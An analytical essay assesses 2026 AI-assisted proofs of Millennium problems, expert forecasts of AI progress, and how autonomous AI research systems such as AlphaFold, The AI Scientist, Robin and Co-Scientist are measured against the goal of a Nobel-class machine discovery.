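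Hassabis was nearly right about the date, although another company produced the result first. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as its core shrinks, until the equations produce a singularity. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. A computer checked it in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments.

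OpenAI had set its model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems a week earlier. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown: "We didn't expect it to solve any." The agents worked for about 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions, and said he got no answer. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. This makes it harder for anyone applying King's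 criteria to show that the machine supplied the decisive idea.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, and Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians had verified the proof's 17 million lines of Lean code with several proof-checkers by the next day. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

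MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of the collaboration. He says he steered the search, starting in an easier area of mathematics and moving to one that offered a chance of combining two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

### Whether the panel was wrong

Neither proof has settled LEAP's question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that "solved" means the Clay Institute considers the problem solved. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported on 9 September that the institute had not accepted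 the Navier–Stokes proof, and under these rules it could not have done so. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize money.

The institute could therefore award the prize for either proof in late 2028 at the earliest. LEAP's 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", even though AI helped solve two of the problems in 2026, and the experts who gave it 10% will score well. The 2030 question could resolve either way. The institute decided to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved before 2026, seven years after the proof was published.

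Judging how much AI contributed may also be difficult. The AI's part counts as substantial help only if five mathematicians judge that it is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. If Masullo's proof holds up, the five could reasonably doubt that the AI's part meets the last condition.

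If a forecaster sets the Clay rules aside and counts 2026 as a success for AI, the panel's 20% by 2030 looks too low. But one event can't show that the panel is badly calibrated, because even a well-calibrated panel should see about one in five of its 20% forecasts come true. Mayland gave 40% by 2030. A success is twice as likely on his figure as on the panel's, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour his view by two to one, which is a modest shift. Measuring calibration properly takes many forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

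Other forecasts of AI progress have also been too cautious. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Metaculus' median date for an AI independently solving one had moved later, from December 2033 in February 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026. At least one cautious forecast was right. The 87 people who answered Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) gave a 0.1% chance of this happening before July 2025, and it did not happen.

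Together, these misses are better evidence of a bias towards caution than the Riemann proof alone. But they are not independent, because all of them concern mathematics or software, where the same few families of models made the progress. People also notice surprises more readily than forecasts that came true. The misses justify moving expected dates for AI in mathematics and programming years earlier, but the case for doing the same in biology is weaker.

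### From proofs to laboratories

The main difference is how hard it is to check an answer. OpenAI needed 17 hours to verify its Navier–Stokes proof in Lean, with no new observations of the world. A biologist whose tissue takes weeks to grow cannot test thousands of ideas in that time, however good they are. The Millennium problems were also precisely stated and agreed to be important. People chose them in 2000, so solving one is little evidence that a machine can decide what is worth studying.

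LEAP's experts were cautious about laboratory science in the same survey. They expected AI-discovered drugs to provide 5% of the sales of recently approved American drugs by 2030 and 25% by 2040. Superforecasters, unusually, expected more than the experts, at 45% by 2040. Respondents with low forecasts often cited the time regulators take, and one put the median approval time at over ten years.

The Riemann proof also falls short on explanation, which Kitano's second goal requires. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians do not yet know what the proof can teach them beyond the fact that the hypothesis is true.

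Even so, the results count against one common reason for doubting the challenge. Sceptics on the LEAP panel had argued that the Millennium problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs" that the current kind of AI could not make. They were wrong within about a year, and people make much the same argument about Nobel-class science. The remaining case against 2050 depends more on experiments and the choice of problems than on a general lack of ingenuity in AI.

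### The wait for a prize

Read literally, "win a Nobel Prize by 2050" also requires time for the discovery to be recognized. If recognition takes 20 to 30 years, an AI would have to make its discovery between 2020 and 2030 to win by 2050. Santo Fortunato and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2014 that waits of more than 20 years had become common. Before 1940, about 11% of physics prizes, 15% of chemistry prizes and 24% of medicine prizes came that long after the discovery. Since 1985, the shares had been 60%, 52% and 45%.

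The wait between publication and prize varies widely, though. Shirakawa and his colleagues published on conducting plastics in 1977 and won in 2000, while Yamanaka reprogrammed mouse cells in 2006 and won in 2012. AlphaFold's makers won about three years after publishing the system's details. A committee can apparently move fast when a result is easy to check and thousands of scientists adopt it at once, and a machine's discovery might attract that kind of attention.

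The delay between discovery and prize also helps in interpreting the median Metaculus forecast of June 2039. With a wait of 20 years, a prize on that date would reward a discovery from 2019, before any machine had a plausible claim. With a wait of three years, as for AlphaFold, the discovery would come in 2036. Metaculus users must therefore expect unusually quick recognition or have given the delay little thought. Someone who expects the usual wait would put the first prize well after 2039, even if they agree with Rodriques that the discovery will come by 2030.

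## How AlphaFold and later AI research systems measure up

AlphaFold's makers won a Nobel Prize for it. Whether that means a machine has done Nobel-class science depends on who chose the question, proposed the answer, ran the test and checked the result. People and machines split those jobs differently in AlphaFold, Sakana's The AI Scientist, FutureHouse's Robin and Google's Co-Scientist.

### AlphaFold and the 2024 prize

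A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2 takes the sequence of amino acids and aligns it with related sequences from other organisms, because positions that change together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. A neural network trained on structures biologists had already determined then predicts the positions of the atoms. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drug-like molecules and one another.

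People did almost everything else. Biologists posed the folding problem decades ago and determined the structures that the network learned from. They also tested it independently through CASP, a recurring assessment that compares predictions with unreleased structures. King writes that "prediction alone is not scientific autonomy" and classes AlphaFold as predictive AI, which performs no experiments and does not revise hypotheses.

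The Nobel committee for chemistry therefore rewarded people for inventing a method. Scientific American likewise says that both AI-related prizes of 2024, including the physics prize for pioneers of neural networks, honoured human advances in the science behind AI systems rather than advances made by AI.

Rudan (2026), in *Editor's view*, instead presents AlphaFold as an example of machine-led discovery because it learned from data without a traditional hypothesis. But he also counts instrument makers among the great scientists, including Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, who saw microorganisms through a microscope he had developed. AlphaFold's makers fit that description well, and the discovery of microorganisms is credited to van Leeuwenhoek rather than to his microscope. The prize is good evidence that a machine's output can matter at Nobel level, but it is little evidence about whether the machine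 worked autonomously.

### A machine-learning paper from idea to manuscript

Sakana's The AI Scientist does much more of the research process, in a field where an experiment is usually just a computer program. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe four phases:

1. The system proposes ideas within a subfield that the user names, and discards those that too closely resemble published work.
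2. It writes code to test an idea, runs it and tries to repair any errors. It explores many variants in parallel and builds on the ones that a language model judges most promising.
3. It writes a paper in the standard conference format, searching the literature for works to cite.
4. An automated reviewer scores the paper.

The system's second version produced the main result. With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop's reviewers assessed 43 papers and knew that some came from an AI, but not which. One of the three AI papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as it had planned to do with any successful paper.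 Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes it as, to the company's knowledge, the first fully AI-generated paper to pass the same review as human scientists' work.

The team had given the system the workshop's theme and picked the most promising outputs at each stage. They checked that each idea suited the workshop, the code ran and did what the idea required, and the formatting was correct. Nobody edited the papers. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, along with others. That is a fair defence of the claim that a machine wrote them, but because the team selected them, they don't show how good the system's typical paper is.

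The standard was also low, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Three ordinary submissions, each with a 70% chance, would average about two acceptances and get at least one 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). One acceptance in three is slightly below that average, although three papers are too few to show a real difference. The team's own reviewers judged none of the three good enough for the main conference. Common faults included underdeveloped ideas, code that did not implement the main idea correctly, and inaccurate citations.

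King, who had no part in the work, credits the system with automating the production of papers but finds its insights "largely incremental" and closely tied to the code it starts from. The second criticism applies less to the workshop paper, which came from the version that writes its own starting code.

Sakana's best evidence for future progress is that papers score higher when the system uses newer models or more computing power. The scores come from an automated reviewer that predicts conference decisions about as well as people do. Both reach a balanced accuracy of 66%, where guessing would give about 50%. But the automated reviewer is more lenient. It approved 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers used for comparison approved 17% of rejected papers. Because of this leniency, its scores can show that papers are becoming more competent but are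 poorly suited to detecting an exceptional one.

### A drug candidate for an eye disease

Robin works on biology, where a computer cannot run most of the experiments. In the preprint *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the system on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. They gave Robin the name of the disease, and its literature agents reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the damage, each with a laboratory test. A language model ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal was to help the cells that support the retina clear away debris. Robin then drew on about 400 papers to propose 30 existing drugs, and ranked them the same way.

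People then tested the five highest-ranked candidates in the laboratory, replacing the material that Robin had suggested feeding to the cells with fluorescent beads, which were easier to get. They uploaded the measurements and told Robin what kind of analysis to do. One drug, Y-27632, worked, so Robin suggested measuring which genes it switched on, and people ran that experiment too. Robin's analysis found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells pump out fats.

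Robin used the first results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Robin's analysis showed a 7.5-fold increase in the clearing of debris, but a human analysis of the same experiment showed a 1.75-fold increase. The disagreement does not refute the result, since both analyses showed an improvement, but it shows why people still needed to check Robin's work. Robin can run an analysis ten times and look for a consensus, but that will not remove an error that all ten runs share.

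The idea was only partly new. One paper that Robin found had already shown that Y-27632 helps retinal support cells clear material, and other researchers had suggested drugs of this class for the wet form of the disease. Ghareeb and colleagues say that Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form because they help clear debris. King accepts that combining known facts can be creative, but he would ask how much the combination changed what people could explain or do, which for ripasudil depends on whether it helps patients.

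*Nature* published the study on 19 May 2026. *Robin* (Ghareeb, 2026), a note on the journal version, mentions validation in primary human retinal cells, which come directly from human tissue. The team's claims have also become more modest. The preprint called Robin the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a new drug candidate, although it also described the approach as semi-autonomous. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) more accurately calls it the first multi-agent system in biology to combine hypotheses, experimental strategy, data analysis and follow-up in one workflow.

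### Google's Co-Scientist and the question of novelty

Google's Co-Scientist focuses on developing hypotheses. A scientist describes a goal in ordinary language, and agents built on Google's Gemini model search the literature and propose hypotheses. Other agents criticise these, compare them in debates, and refine the better ones. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, like those used in chess, that rises when it beats another hypothesis.

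*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026, the journal version) reports that, across 203 research goals, the system's hypotheses were rated higher as it spent more time on them. But these ratings come from the system's own tournament, so they show mainly that the hypotheses became more likely to win its debates. In a more independent test, experts ranked Co-Scientist's answers on 11 goals against those of three other AI models. Its average rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and random ranking would give 2.5, so the experts preferred it only slightly.

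The laboratory results are more informative. In work on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, cancer specialists chose five drugs to test from 30 of Co-Scientist's top-ranked proposals for reusing approved drugs. Three reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. The most potent, binimetinib, was not a new idea, because doctors had already tried it in a clinical trial for relapsed leukaemia, with limited success. Co-Scientist suggested using it in patients who had not yet been treated.

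The team then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no previous evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three of the proposals, and one of them, KIRA6, worked in the laboratory. It reached half its maximum effect on one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar and on non-leukaemia control cells at 180 nanomolar, which suggests that a dose could kill the cancer and spare healthy tissue. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed about five and ten times the control cells' dose. Co-Scientist's own output included earlier research on KIRA6's target in this leukaemia and a rating of the idea as only moderately new.

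Experts selected three of the system's proposed targets for liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small lab-grown pieces of liver tissue without harming the cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat cancer.

The most striking result concerned stretches of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes between species of bacteria. A research group had found, but not yet published, that this DNA reaches so many species by using tails from different viruses that infect bacteria. Given minimal background, Co-Scientist produced the same explanation in two days and ranked it first among its hypotheses. This is strong evidence that the system can produce a hypothesis as good as an expert's. But the researchers had already made the discovery, so they knew the question they set had an interesting answer. King considers rediscovery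 weaker evidence than work on an unsolved problem, partly because earlier publications may contain hints.

None of the laboratory-tested proposals is a new principle of biology. The leukaemia and liver results apply known drugs or targets in new ways. The scientists who asked for the bacterial explanation already knew it, although it was new to readers.

### The four systems against the challenge

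The levels in the last column apply King's definitions of autonomy to the decisions that people made in each case.

| System | Who chose the question | Who proposed the hypothesis | Who ran the experiment | Who checked the result | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | People | Nobody; it predicts structures from data | Nobody; it only computes | People, using laboratory structures | 1 |
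| Sakana's The AI Scientist | People set the theme; the system chose the topic | The system | The system, on computers | Its automated reviewer, then human reviewers | 2 for the workshop papers; nearer 3 without human filtering |
| Robin | People named the disease | The system | People | The system and people | 2 |
| Co-Scientist | People | The system; experts chose which to test | People | People | 2 |

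All four fall short of the challenge. AlphaFold's work is as important as a Nobel-class discovery, but the system had very little autonomy. The other systems make more of the decisions, but none has produced a result of comparable importance. People also chose the broad subject every time, so none meets Kitano's second goal, which requires the system to make strategic choices about what to study.

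King's robot Adam, at level 3, is more autonomous than Robin and Co-Scientist, although its main results date from 2009. Progress since then has been in breadth. Co-Scientist, unlike Adam, can work on questions about both cancer and bacteria.

The systems' low autonomy is partly a design choice. Nature Asia reports that the Robin and Co-Scientist teams both intend to always keep a scientist involved. The levels in the table therefore describe how people used the systems and may understate what the systems could do alone. Human involvement does not always help. King cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

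### Tests of whole projects

Tests that give many systems the same tasks avoid some of the problems of individual cases. Doug Downey and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle tested 57 AI agents. Scientific American reported in October 2025 that the agents completed specific research tasks about 70% of the time. They succeeded only 1% of the time when they had to come up with an idea, plan and run an experiment, and analyse the data for a full report.

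These two figures are more compatible than they look. An agent with a 70% chance of getting each step right would complete a 13-step project about 1% of the time (0.7¹³). Real steps are not independent, and an agent can sometimes go back and fix a mistake, but the calculation shows how sensitive whole projects are to small errors. The score could also rise quickly. At 90% per step, the agent would finish 25% of projects, and at 95%, 51%. A low score on whole projects is therefore weak evidence that success is decades away.

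The 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on the field, reports that AI systems score below 20% when they try to replicate published papers. Replication should be easier than original research in one way, because somebody has already chosen the question and the method.

Both results probably no longer reflect the best systems as of December 2026. Lu and colleagues cite research finding that the length of task AI can reliably complete was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have quadrupled in the 14 months since October 2025. The agents that proved the Navier–Stokes result in September 2026 also completed a very long project, with a computer to check the proof. No comparable test shows how often the newest agents can complete a laboratory project, which is the figure forecasters most need.

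### Whether progress is ahead of schedule

In August 2026 King wrote that "progress is ahead of schedule" on the challenge. He has worked on AI research systems for more than two decades and knows the technical record as well as anyone, but he also has a stake in the challenge as a co-organiser.

The best support for his view comes from robotic laboratories. A-Lab makes inorganic materials and uses the results to choose what to try next. SAMPLE designs, builds and tests proteins in repeated cycles. In 2026 another group's agents translated chemical procedures from published papers into instructions for a robot, corrected the steps it could not perform and had it carry out the procedures. Connecting a system like Robin to such laboratories looks like an engineering problem, and 24 years is a long time to solve it.

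King's word "schedule" is harder to justify, because Kitano set a final date but no intermediate ones, and the milestones in King's survey, such as robots that recover from failed experiments, have no dates. King also writes that no existing system matches "the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist", and that current systems rarely invent new experimental techniques. His verdict is best read as an expert's impression that the field has moved faster than he expected.

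Readers cannot work out a success rate from developers' own case studies, because developers choose which cases to publish. The Robin preprint reports laboratory results only for macular degeneration, although the system also generated proposals for ten other diseases. Users had given Co-Scientist 203 research goals by February 2025, and the journal article describes laboratory evidence from three areas of biomedicine. The teams had a good reason to be selective, since experiments are slow and expensive.

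The leukaemia study also lacks a comparison group. Three of the first five drugs worked in cells, but specialists had picked those five from a longer list, and the study doesn't show how many would have worked if the same specialists had chosen five without Co-Scientist. In a better study, researchers would choose unsolved problems in advance, give them to human teams with and without the AI, have outside laboratories test the proposals, and publish every failure.
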